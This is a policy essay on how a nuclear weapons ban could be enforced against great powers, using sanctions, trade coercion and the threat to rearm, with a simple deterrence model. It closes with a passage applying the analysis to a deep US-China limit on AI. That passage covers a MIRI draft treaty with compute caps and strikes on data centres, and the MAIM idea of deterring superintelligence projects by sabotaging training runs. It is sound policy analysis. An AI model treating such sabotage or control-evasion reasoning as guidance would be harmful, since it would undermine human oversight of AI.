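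In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, the G7 group of rich democracies threatened "massive consequences" if Russia attacked. The threat did not deter Putin, who may have expected sanctions as mild as those that followed his seizure of Crimea in 2014. After the invasion, the United Nations General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but the Assembly cannot order sanctions.

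About forty governments imposed sanctions anyway, including the United States, all the members of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Switzerland. They barred major Russian banks from Western finance and stopped exporting advanced chips and many other goods to Russia. Their countries had about a seventh of the world's people but more than half of its economic output. China, India, Brazil, Turkey and the Gulf states did not join.

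Their most striking measure was to freeze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total, within days and without a vote at the United Nations. Confiscating the money has proved much harder. Most of it sits with Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks, and Belgium fears that Russia could win damages against it. In December 2025 European leaders failed to agree on using the assets to back a loan to Ukraine, and borrowed €90 billion themselves instead.

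Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026) reported that the argument over the assets was still deadlocked in September 2026. Firestone's *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine* (2026) argued that the only legal way to take Russia's money is to transfer it as payment of the reparations Russia owes. Russia has meanwhile used its own courts. A Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear sued the Russian central bank in Belgium to block the ruling (The Moscow Times, *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court*, 2026).

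Freezing reserves might also work less well a second time. A government planning a breakout could first move its money into gold or banks in friendly countries. Russia sold most of its American government bonds in 2018, and would otherwise have lost access to even more money when its reserves were frozen in 2022.

### What the sanctions cost Russia

The table gives a rough measure of the damage by comparing the International Monetary Fund's forecasts from just before and just after the invasion with the figures Russia's statistics agency later reported.

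| Year | Growth forecast, January 2022 (%) | Growth forecast, April 2022 (%) | Reported growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.8 | −8.5 | about −1.4 |
| 2023 | 2.1 | −2.3 | about 4.1 |

The April forecast implied that Russia's output in 2023 would be about 15 per cent below the path expected before the war. Reported output was a little over 2 per cent below that path, and strong growth in 2024 closed most or all of the gap.

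These figures make Russia's economy look healthier than it is. A government that spends heavily on shells and soldiers' pay raises its reported output without making its people richer. The central bank had to raise its interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024 to contain inflation, and growth fell to about 1 per cent in 2025. The figures also do not isolate the effect of sanctions, since the war drove workers abroad and high oil prices helped Russia in 2022.

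Trade changed much more than output. By early 2025 the European Union was importing over four-fifths less from Russia than three years earlier. Gazprom, the state gas company, had lost most of its European market, and in 2023 it reported its first annual loss since 1999. But Russia found other customers. Its trade with China grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024. India had bought very little Russian oil before the war, but by 2024 it was getting more than a third of its imported crude from Russia.

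Russia also bought much of what the sanctions were meant to deny it. European exports to Kyrgyzstan rose several-fold after the invasion, and traders sent many of the goods on to Russia. Other traders shipped goods through Turkey, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics found that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods important to its weapons makers were only about a tenth below their pre-sanctions level.

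Russia and its partners assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers, with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, to sell oil above the price cap the G7 set in December 2022.

The governments imposing sanctions also limited the harm to their own economies. The European Union banned seaborne Russian crude only from December 2022, more than nine months into the war, and was still buying Russian gas in 2025. Russia itself cut pipeline gas deliveries to Europe in the summer of 2022, and European gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level. The League of Nations had left oil off its list of sanctions against Italy for similar reasons.

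The EU was still expanding its sanctions on Russia in November 2026, the fifth year of the war in Ukraine. On 16 November it listed 113 more people and companies, including firms that manage Russian refineries and companies that support the shadow fleet, according to Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026). The list included nearly 50 banks and financial institutions, as Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026) reported, and Russia maintained that it could withstand the pressure. A week later the EU was working on a further package, described in Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions* (2026). On 25 November it restricted trade with another 15 organisations linked to Russia's arms industry, according to Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). The number of banks still left to list shows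 that the earlier sanctions were far from complete.

The sanctions have made the war more expensive for Russia and some weapons harder to build, but they have not made it withdraw from Ukraine. A ruler who believed that his country's survival depended on a bomb would probably accept losses on this scale, and he would have the bomb long before the losses mounted up.

Supporters of a nuclear ban can fairly reply that the coalition against a nuclear breakout would be larger. Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not threaten China or India, but a Russian nuclear monopoly would threaten both. If they stopped buying Russian oil and selling Russia electronics, Russia's losses would be several times greater. But Russia produces only about 2 per cent of the world's output, so of the three strongest military powers, it is the easiest for other countries to stop trading with.

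### How China answered American tariffs

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside machines such as electric motors and missiles. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule covered sales to every country, including those not involved in the dispute.

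Factories ran short within weeks. Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan. By then the American tariff on most Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent. The two governments agreed that month to cut their tariffs sharply, and in the summer the United States lifted its recent restrictions on sales of chip-design software to China.

The dispute escalated again in the autumn. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. When he met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its new export rules for a year, and Trump lowered one of his tariffs.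 China kept the licensing rules it had introduced in April.

The United States, the world's strongest economy, eased export controls it had justified on national security grounds within months of losing a steady supply of magnets. American leaders would probably bear more hardship to stop a nuclear breakout than to win a tariff dispute, but smaller economies would find it harder to hold out. Perkovich and Acton had expected states to fear retaliation from a powerful violator, and that fear now looks well founded.

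Enforcers could prepare by building up stockpiles and finding other suppliers before a crisis. This would also meet Iklé's demand that they show in advance that they are willing to make sacrifices. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and China could withhold another product instead.

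### Could anyone punish the United States?

Pan's question about Washington is the hardest to answer. In 2024 the United States spent about as much on its armed forces as the next nine countries combined, and oceans separate it from every other great power, so an attack to stop it from building a bomb is close to unthinkable.

Sanctions against the United States would be difficult too, because the dollar makes up more than half of the world's foreign currency reserves and most large banks need access to it. The Iran nuclear agreement gives some idea of what might happen. When the United States left it in 2018, inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The other parties could not punish the United States for leaving, or even protect their own trade with Iran from American penalties.

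The European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but large firms such as the French oil company Total left Iran anyway. Britain, France and Germany then set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

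## Is the threat to rearm the only penalty that reaches a major power?

Sanctions and air strikes work best when the enforcers are much stronger than the violator, and it would be hard to assemble a coalition much stronger than the United States or China. Rebuilding nuclear weapons, known as reconstitution, doesn't require such a coalition. If a great power broke the ban, each of its rivals could build bombs in its own factories and for its own defence. The violator would soon face the same weapons it had hoped to have alone, and a ruler who foresaw this might not break the ban.

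### From the Acheson–Lilienthal Plan to "weaponless deterrence"

The idea of deterring a breakout by threatening to rearm dates back at least to the Acheson–Lilienthal Plan of 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned the dangerous nuclear plants, but no United Nations guard could have held a plant against the army of the country where it stood. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) explains that the planners wanted to spread the plants among the main powers. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs, so nobody would gain much by going first.

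Jonathan Schell came to a similar idea in a different way. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security* traces it to a 1978 conversation between Schell and William Shawn, the editor of *The New Yorker*, in which they concluded that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons could itself deter rearmament after abolition. Schell developed the idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*, where he looked for a way to abolish nuclear weapons without a world government, which hardly anyone wanted.

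Schell's solution, "weaponless deterrence", was to extend nuclear deterrence to a world without nuclear weapons. States would dismantle every weapon, but the treaty would let them keep stocks of bomb material, trained workers and factories so that they could produce weapons within weeks. Each state would know that if it rearmed, the others would too. In Schell's words, which Ford quotes, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Specialists now call such a capacity a virtual arsenal. Perkovich and Acton use "surge capability" for a slower version that would take months.

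Schell's plan would also freeze borders and political arrangements where they stood. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, asked in The New York Review of Books whose status quo this was and who would preserve it. Schell had written that abolition would be enforced by each nation's knowledge that nobody would gain from a breakdown, "not … any world police force". But a government that badly wants to change a border may think it would gain.

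### How the idea entered American policy

Christopher Ford, the Bush administration's special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, took up reconstitution in Nagasaki in August 2007, when he asked what would keep a nuclear-free world at zero. In *Disarmament and Non-Nuclear Stability in Tomorrow's World*, Ford (2007) points out that the fewer nuclear weapons there are, the more each one is worth, so abolition would increase the temptation to build some. He didn't think a reformed Security Council could be the whole answer, because a world harmonious enough for the Council to act quickly and reliably would need it much less.

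Ford suggested three further protections. Improved conventional weapons could partly replace nuclear deterrence. Missile defences could make a few illegal bombs less useful and give other governments more time to respond. A violator should also expect to face "countervailing reconstitution", meaning that other states would quickly build arsenals to match its own.

The United States was already applying part of this logic to its own stockpile. It kept spare warheads in storage in case relations with another power worsened or a weapon type developed a fault. If its factories could make new warheads quickly, it would need fewer spares. Ford thought that the nuclear-weapon states might eventually keep no weapons at all and rely instead on their capacity to build them. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the Obama administration also planned to improve the factories so that it could store fewer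 warheads, though it was not planning to eliminate the whole arsenal.

Ford (2007) argues in *Achieving and Sustaining Nuclear Weapons Elimination* that no treaty can make disarmament technically irreversible, because people will still know how to build a bomb, so governments can only try to ensure that any state that rebuilds expects to end up less secure than before.

In Nagasaki, Ford added that it would not be safe to extend the principle to every country, meaning that only the states that have nuclear weapons now should keep the capacity to rebuild them. This would prevent dozens of countries from being weeks away from a bomb, but it would also preserve the inequality that many other governments want abolition to end.

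### How quickly would the others have to catch up?

Suppose a ruler is deciding whether to break out. If he complies, his country gets a benefit *R* every month. If he breaks out, it gets a larger benefit, *T*, for the *L* months in which it alone has nuclear weapons. Once its rivals have caught up, it gets only *P* a month. The ruler cares less about the future than the present, so he gives each month *d* times the weight of the month before, where *d* is less than 1.

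Added up over all future months, complying is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Breaking out is worth *T*(1 − *d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*) for the months of monopoly plus *d*ᴸ*P*/(1 − *d*) for the time after that. Complying is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T* − *d*ᴸ(*T* − *P*), which rearranges to:

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, and 0.9ᴸ falls to 0.5 when *L* is about 6.6. The threat to rearm restrains this ruler only if the others can catch up within about six and a half months.

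These payoffs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them. The table keeps *R* at 3 and *P* at 1, and gives the longest lag, in months, at which a state still does better by complying.

| Monthly gain from a monopoly (*T*) | Very impatient ruler (*d* = 0.8) | Impatient ruler (*d* = 0.9) | Patient ruler (*d* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 69 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 11 |

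The threat to rearm might deter a patient ruler even if rivals would need years to rebuild. But a ruler who is losing a war or expects a coup has little reason to care about next year, so the threat is weakest in a crisis. Missile defences would help because they reduce *T*. If they cut *T* from 10 to 5, the impatient ruler's rivals would have 6.6 months to catch up instead of 2.4.

The lag *L* is the time between the violator's first bombs and those of its rivals, so it depends on how soon the violation is detected as well as on how fast each side can build. Suppose the violator needs twelve months to build its first bombs, inspectors discover the work after eight, and rivals need nine months to build their own. The rivals finish five months behind, which is soon enough in the first example. If their governments spend two months arguing about the evidence, they finish seven months behind,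 which is too late.

Governments would have good reason to argue over whether to rearm, because building a bomb in response to a false alarm would itself break the ban and look like breakout to everyone else. Rearming doesn't require a collective decision, but each government would still have to decide for itself, quickly and on imperfect evidence.

Rebuilding might also take much longer than a few weeks. The United States stopped mass-producing plutonium cores for its warheads in 1989, when work halted at the Rocky Flats plant near Denver. A law passed in December 2014 required the government to show during 2027 that it could make 80 cores a year. The first new core certified for the stockpile under that effort came in October 2024, almost ten years after the law passed, even though the country had thousands of warheads and a large budget for making them. A government in an emergency could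 move faster, because it would accept cruder bombs and lower safety standards, and could reuse old cores if the treaty let it keep them.

### When a return to nuclear weapons is no punishment

The longest lag that still deters the violator also depends on how bad the rearmed world is for it. If *P* is 2.5 instead of 1, the others have to catch up within about two months. If *P* equals *R*, no lag is short enough, because the violator gets a temporary monopoly and then a situation no worse than the one it left. Iklé made this objection to responses that only restore the position as it would have been without the agreement. The threat to rearm is a penalty only for a state that prefers a world without nuclear weapons to one in which both it and its rivals have them.

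India and Pakistan provide a partial test of whether the threat to rearm deters. By the early 1990s each had what amounted to a virtual arsenal. James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, said in 1993 that both could assemble nuclear weapons "within a very short period of time", and that there was very little difference between having them and being a few days away. India tested nuclear devices anyway on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own seventeen days later.

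Pakistan answered India's 1998 nuclear tests with its own about as quickly as anyone could ask, but the prospect of that response did not deter India. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained the tests to President Clinton partly by pointing to China's nuclear weapons, and his party had long promised to make India an open nuclear power. For his government, having both India and Pakistan openly nuclear was apparently not much worse than the existing situation, and may have been better. The case is only a partial test because neither country had joined the NPT and other states had never given up their weapons. In a nuclear-free world, India could not have cited a Chinese arsenal.

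### Schelling's nervous world

The formula assumes that the violator waits while its rivals catch up, which Thomas Schelling thought very unlikely. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complains that people who had spent half a century studying the stability of nuclear deterrence had hardly studied the stability of a world without nuclear weapons. Nobody seemed to have worked through what would happen in a major war.

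Schelling points out that the world of 1939 had no nuclear weapons, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war was over. The Americans needed about five years to make their first bombs. States that had already built nuclear weapons could rebuild them much faster, some perhaps in weeks. He thinks the useful question about any country is how many weapons it could produce, and how soon. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and he thinks even responsible governments would secretly keep some bomb material, because each would have to assume that the others were doing so.

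When war looked likely, all of these governments would race to rearm. Schelling considers what the winner of the race might do:

- It could use its first bombs on its enemies' nuclear plants, keep building more, and demand surrender.
- It could threaten a nuclear attack unless its enemies stopped rearming and let its inspectors, or saboteurs, search for their plants and material.
- It could try to kill the enemy's leaders with a nuclear strike and demand surrender from whoever was left.

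Schelling concludes that the former nuclear powers would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of each other's plants to attack, and that any war could become a nuclear war. Each government would regard such an attack as self-defence, since it would expect the same treatment if it lost the race to rearm.

In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn argued that a state ahead in a rearmament race might feel it was doing a "great public service" by stopping the race before the balance of terror returned. He thought the surest way to stop the race was to stop the other side.

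If the violator is certain to stop the others from catching up, *L* has no end, *d*ᴸ shrinks to zero, and the condition fails whenever a monopoly is better than complying. More realistically, let *s* be the chance that the violator stops them for good, and assume that trying costs it nothing. The condition becomes:

(1 − *s*)*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the numbers from the first example, the rivals have to catch up within the following times.

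| Chance that the violator stops its rivals (%) | Longest lag at which complying pays (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 |
| 25 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 1.7 |
| 50 or more | No lag is short enough |

Rivals that rearm slowly are easier to stop, because the violator has more time to build bombs and find their plants.

### Would the leader really attack?

The record of nuclear monopolies is mixed. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to force the Soviet Union to stop developing a bomb during that time, but their government did not try. In 1963 the Kennedy administration explored attacking China's nuclear plants, and in 1969 Soviet officials sounded out the Americans about a Soviet attack on them. Neither country attacked. Schelling counts about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons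 and did not use them.

Israel, however, has behaved much more as he feared. It is the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, and it has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. It used conventional weapons against weaker states, so these attacks are better evidence of how a strong state treats a weak one than of how two great powers would treat each other. But they show that a government will go to war to preserve its lead.

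American restraint towards the Soviet Union is also only partly reassuring. The United States acquired its nuclear monopoly while fighting Germany and Japan, and was tired of war. A government that had broken a universal ban to get its monopoly would probably be more willing to use it, and would know it had only months to do so.

Schelling's critics thought he exaggerated the temptation. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009) traces Schelling's argument to the assumption that nuclear weapons are so powerful that governments in a major crisis would find them irresistible. Michael Mazarr, an American analyst who edited a 1997 book on virtual arsenals, thought it highly unlikely that any state would plan to launch its weapons as it reassembled them. Ford replies that he can't see where this confidence comes from. Unless the slower state's factories were invulnerable, the faster state would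 have a strong reason to strike.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading advocate of abolition, argued that states would rebuild gradually and that the first weapons back in service would steady the rest of the crisis. Ford finds this an astonishing concession from someone who wanted to dismantle ready weapons. If they calm a crisis, it isn't clear why states should get rid of them. Blair could answer that he wanted to reduce the risk of accidents in ordinary times, but that wouldn't explain why states should enter a crisis without them.

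### Can the factories survive?

If the violator can't destroy its rivals' ability to rebuild, *s* is small and the original condition roughly holds. So a virtual arsenal has to survive an attack. Perkovich and Acton find a contradiction in Schell's plan. He wanted states to scatter their weapons production in a crisis so that nobody could destroy it. But he also wanted intrusive inspections to make sure the plants were not already producing weapons, which would necessarily reveal where the plants were. An enemy could then hit them before production was scattered.

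An attacker would not need nuclear weapons to damage a state's ability to rearm. Israel and the United States wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants in 2025 with conventional bombs. Much of Iran's enriched uranium may have survived, which suggests that a state could protect its nuclear material more easily than the plants that make it. A state relying on the threat to rearm would then want to keep finished bomb cores well hidden, which is very close to keeping the bombs.

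States could protect their plants by burying them deeply or building many. The 1946 planners' idea of spreading plants among countries would also help, because a violator would have to attack several great powers at once. If Russia broke out, for example, it would have to stop the United States, China, Britain and France, and probably India. Any one of them that ended up with a few bombs could retaliate. This is an advantage of reconstitution over a two-sided race, and Schelling gives it little attention in his account of the winner's options. But several former nuclear powers rearming at the same time would frighten one another as well as the violator.

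Schelling mentions a possible way out of a rearmament race, a crash "rearmament agreement" under which all sides would build small deterrent forces while the disarmament treaty's inspectors watched. Negotiators could write this into the ban in advance, with a ceiling on how many weapons each state may build in reply to a proven breakout. The agreement would lower the risk that the race ends in an attack, but it would also make the threat to rearm less frightening, because the violator would end up with a small, recognised arsenal.

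Michael Quinlan, once the most senior civil servant in Britain's defence ministry, preferred real weapons because of these dangers. He thought the world would be more stable in the long run if a few states kept modest arsenals, well in the background of world politics, than if there were only virtual arsenals.

### Would the hedge undo the ban?

Keeping weapons factories ready might gradually undermine the ban even if nobody broke out. In his reply to Perkovich and Acton, Harald Müller accepted such virtual arsenals at most as a temporary stage. He thought permanent ones would create two "little monsters" that would eventually prevent abolition.

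The first is a state of mind in which governments that keep bomb factories ready believe that nuclear war could come at any time and that their rivals may be cheating. They would compete to be able to rearm a little faster than one another. If one suspected that a rival was slightly closer to usable weapons, it would have reason to strike first, and Müller thought this risk might become greater than at any point in the Cold War. He was also concerned about his concert of great powers, whose members must regard war among themselves as unthinkable.

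The second is that a virtual arsenal would create a lobby, because the people who maintain it would have jobs, budgets and careers that depend on it. Based on how existing nuclear laboratories behave, Müller expected them to ask for more money, encourage the competition over speed, and probably favour going back to real weapons. Some Soviet biologists likewise wanted a weapons programme to advance their science.

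Patricia Lewis came to a similar conclusion by asking how long a hedge could last. She thought that if countries kept some capacity to rebuild, or perhaps a small cache, the world would either move to a true zero over time or become nuclear-armed again, "probably with different players". She therefore wanted inspectors to plan for complete elimination from the start, however long it took.

Part of Lewis's first outcome could happen without anyone deciding on it. Making a bomb takes skills that people learn on the job. Perkovich and Acton cite the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who found that even computer-controlled machine tools had not replaced highly skilled machinists. If a generation of these machinists died without training successors, the next would have to rediscover much of what they knew. Building a bomb would then be about as hard for the former nuclear powers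 as for any other country.

As weapons skills faded, states would become more equal, but deterrence would become harder. A violator could practise in secret while its honest rivals forgot, so they would need longer to rearm in response, just as the ban began to look secure. If everyone's skills faded at the same rate, the violator would need longer too, and inspectors would have more time to notice.

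Achilles Zaluar, the Brazilian diplomat, did not share this objection to virtual arsenals, mainly because he thought nobody could avoid them. Any advanced industrial country could build nuclear weapons in theory, and dozens already could in practice. He described a weapon like those used on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as old technology, which even Pakistan and North Korea had mastered. Most countries do without such weapons because the non-proliferation regime is strong. He suggested that this latent ability may already have prevented some regional arms races, since each side knew that the other could build weapons too.

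Zaluar also rejected the standard that many critics apply, and compared the risks of abolition with those of the present course. Abolition would remove some risks and bring others. He thought that if one state's breakout led others to break out too, the world would return to deterrence, which is bad but roughly where it is now. He considered the present course, with nuclear weapons spreading to more and more states, more dangerous than abolition. If world politics became more confrontational, he was prepared to see governments pause just short of zero.

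Müller and Zaluar disagree less than they seem to. Zaluar mostly defends an ability to rearm that comes with having physicists, engineers and reactors, while Müller attacks a ready capacity that governments deliberately pay people to maintain. Ford draws the same distinction between reconstitution as deliberate policy and as a by-product of civilian technology. The lobby Müller warns about would be much weaker if the capacity were only a by-product, because no agency would have the job of staying ready. But rearming from civilian technology is slow, and the threat of a slow response may not restrain a great power. Müller's objections probably apply to any capacity fast enough to deter one.

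Schell seems to have moved towards Müller's side. In 1984 he wanted the treaty to permit considerable preparations for making weapons. By 2009 he wanted governments to continue with steps "below zero" after the last warhead was gone, though he still thought that nobody could entirely erase the ability to make them. The final step would be a legal ban that made even possessing a nuclear weapon a crime against humanity.

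### Which states would the threat restrain, and which would it protect?

The threat to rearm would probably restrain the United States best, and Pan Zhenqiang had found no other penalty that could reach it. Russia and China could carry out the threat by building nuclear weapons of their own, without anyone having to bomb the United States or do without the dollar. The United States would then lose a great deal, because its conventional forces count for most in a world without nuclear weapons. In the formula, its *P* is therefore far below its *R*.

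Russia is in the opposite position. Its conventional forces are weaker than NATO's, so its government might not see a return to mutual deterrence as much of a loss. If Russia came to regret giving up its arsenal, the prospect of American and Chinese bombs might not stop it from rebuilding. China is somewhere in between. Its conventional forces are much stronger than they were when Schell wrote, and a rearmed world might bring nuclear weapons to Japan and South Korea, which China would very much dislike.

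The threat to rearm also protects some states better than others. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist who thought that nuclear weapons kept the peace, doubted that weapons factories could deter anything and was sure they could not protect allies. De Gaulle had doubted the American promise to defend Europe even when thousands of warheads backed it, and a promise to build some later would be even less convincing. Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two American physicists, thought instead that a country unable to rearm could safely rely on an ally that could.

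Waltz also worried that an aggressor could quickly seize a city or a strip of territory before anyone had rebuilt a nuclear weapon, then dare its enemies to start a nuclear war to get it back. Rearmament would come too late to prevent the seizure and would be a disproportionate way to reverse it. The danger would be greatest for small neighbours of a great power, such as the Baltic states or Taiwan. The United States, Russia and China could respond to one another's breakout by rebuilding their weapons, but these smaller neighbours would still need another country's army.

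## Which designs would hold if the United States or China broke a deep limit on AI?

Some AI researchers and politicians want the leading powers to stop building more capable AI, or to limit it sharply, until people know how to build it safely. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, which might escape human control or let one country dominate the rest. An agreement among the leading powers to stop or sharply limit this work would be deep AI restraint, and it would face the problem that Schell and Pan saw in nuclear abolition. It would have to bind the United States and China above all, because they are well ahead of everyone else in AI, and each is the only country strong enough to put much pressure on the other.

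### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to a deep limit on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes their statement as brief and non-binding. On 25 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

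President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's text still uses "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' texts. Negotiators of a ban would need a much narrower term than either.

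Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China.

Neither government seems close to accepting a limit. Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Some specialists, such as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices instead of anything like arms control. A practical obstacle, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic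 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), is that neither government has an institution with both the skill to test AI models and authority over national security.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national ban on superintelligence in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence and require companies to pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and noted that Trump had resisted calls for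 more oversight. Democrats take over both houses in January, but Trump could still veto the bill.

If the bill passed, American courts could enforce it against American companies, but Congress could repeal it. The bill would not settle what other countries could do if the United States changed its mind.

### The draft agreement from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Its researchers published a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

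The draft limits the number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that can be used to train an AI model. No government could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than some 2025 models needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Governments would also have 120 days to move almost all their AI chips into declared and monitored data centres. Outside those centres, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Research into getting better AI from the same amount of computing would also stop.

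An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who has power over AI.

The AI Council must agree to any surprise inspection, so the United States could refuse one at an American site. The idea of these inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention's voting rule makes an inspection hard to block, and this plan reverses it. The Council must also agree that a violation has happened before it can order a country to give up chips or call for sanctions, and the United States or China, if accused, would have a vote on its own case.

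The real penalty is in Article XII. Any member with credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, without asking the Council. Outside emergencies, it should try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council before it attacks. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not occupy territory or replace a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the Council could block a finding against itself.

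A country may leave the agreement after twelve months' notice if it first hands over or disables its large chip clusters. If it then tries to build superintelligence, the other members may still attack. This goes further than the nuclear proposals for standing penalties on withdrawal, which would deprive a departing state only of technology it had obtained from abroad.

### Sabotage without a treaty

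In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a voluntary halt would fail. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote. They expect armed forces to want the abilities a halt would forbid, and say governments will break their promises unless threatened with force.

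Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely directly on the threat of sabotage. If one country made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would fear for their survival, because the country might lose control of the AI or use it against them. They would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not start one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers, without a signed agreement.

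Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying. Agents or hackers might then secretly sabotage a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that anyone could protect a large data centre, because burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

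They do want governments to maintain this balance by making their red lines clear, building data centres far from cities, and allowing enough inspection for others to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Governments might also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. That precedent is less reassuring because the United States later left the treaty.

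Scher and colleagues also rely on force in the end, so the two proposals differ less than their authors' views of treaties suggest. The MIRI draft adds inspectors, agreed limits and a legal claim to self-defence. That claim is weak under existing law because a training run is not an armed attack, and its danger would rarely be immediate enough to meet the *Caroline* test.

### How long would existing chips last?

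A government that resumed forbidden training would need chips, and almost all the best ones come from a few factories. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, largely to designs by American companies, and its most advanced factories need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, argues that this concentration makes new chips fairly easy to track. Finding chips companies have already bought is much harder, especially if governments smuggle them, hoard them before a ban or keep them at military sites.

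Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent when measured by electricity use, which is probably higher because Chinese chips do less work per watt. These are the latest detailed figures. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so the totals must be much larger now.

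The table shows how long different stocks of chips would take to carry out forbidden training runs if the chips can share the work and run at a third of their top speed. The stocks are measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 years | 600 years | 6,000 years |
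| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 1 year | 10 years |
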